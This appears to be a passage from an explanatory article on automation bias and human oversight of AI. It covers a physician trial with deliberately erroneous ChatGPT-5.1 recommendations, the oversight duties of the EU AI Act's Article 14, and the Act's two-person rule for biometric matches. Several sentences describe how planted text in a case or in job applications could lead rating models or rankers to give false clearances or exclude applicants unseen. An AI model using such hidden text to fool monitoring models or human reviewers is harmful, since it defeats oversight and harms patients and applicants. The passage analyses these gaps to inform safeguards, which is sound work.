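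### A warning from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a more recent trial, tested an on-screen warning. In it, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The ratings came from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

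This remedy has the best direct evidence of any of these and requires little extra work from the reviewer, but it may work less well against tampering. The researchers put the errors in the recommendation, so the rating models could compare it with an accurate description of the patient. When the planted text is in the case, all three models read it, and they may give a false clearance a green light.

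### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse its output. The high-risk category includes many medical devices and software that filters job applications, but generally not software that triages security alerts.

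Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Whichever date applies, the article does not specify how much a person must review. An employer could give recruiters a button to reverse any rejection, train them about automation bias and still have them open only the applications that the model ranks highest. The recruiters would then never see an applicant whom someone else's hidden text had pushed out of that top group.

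The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles a second read, though the law doesn't require it to be blind. The rule applies only when the system reports a match, so nobody has to check the result if someone tricks the system into reporting no match.
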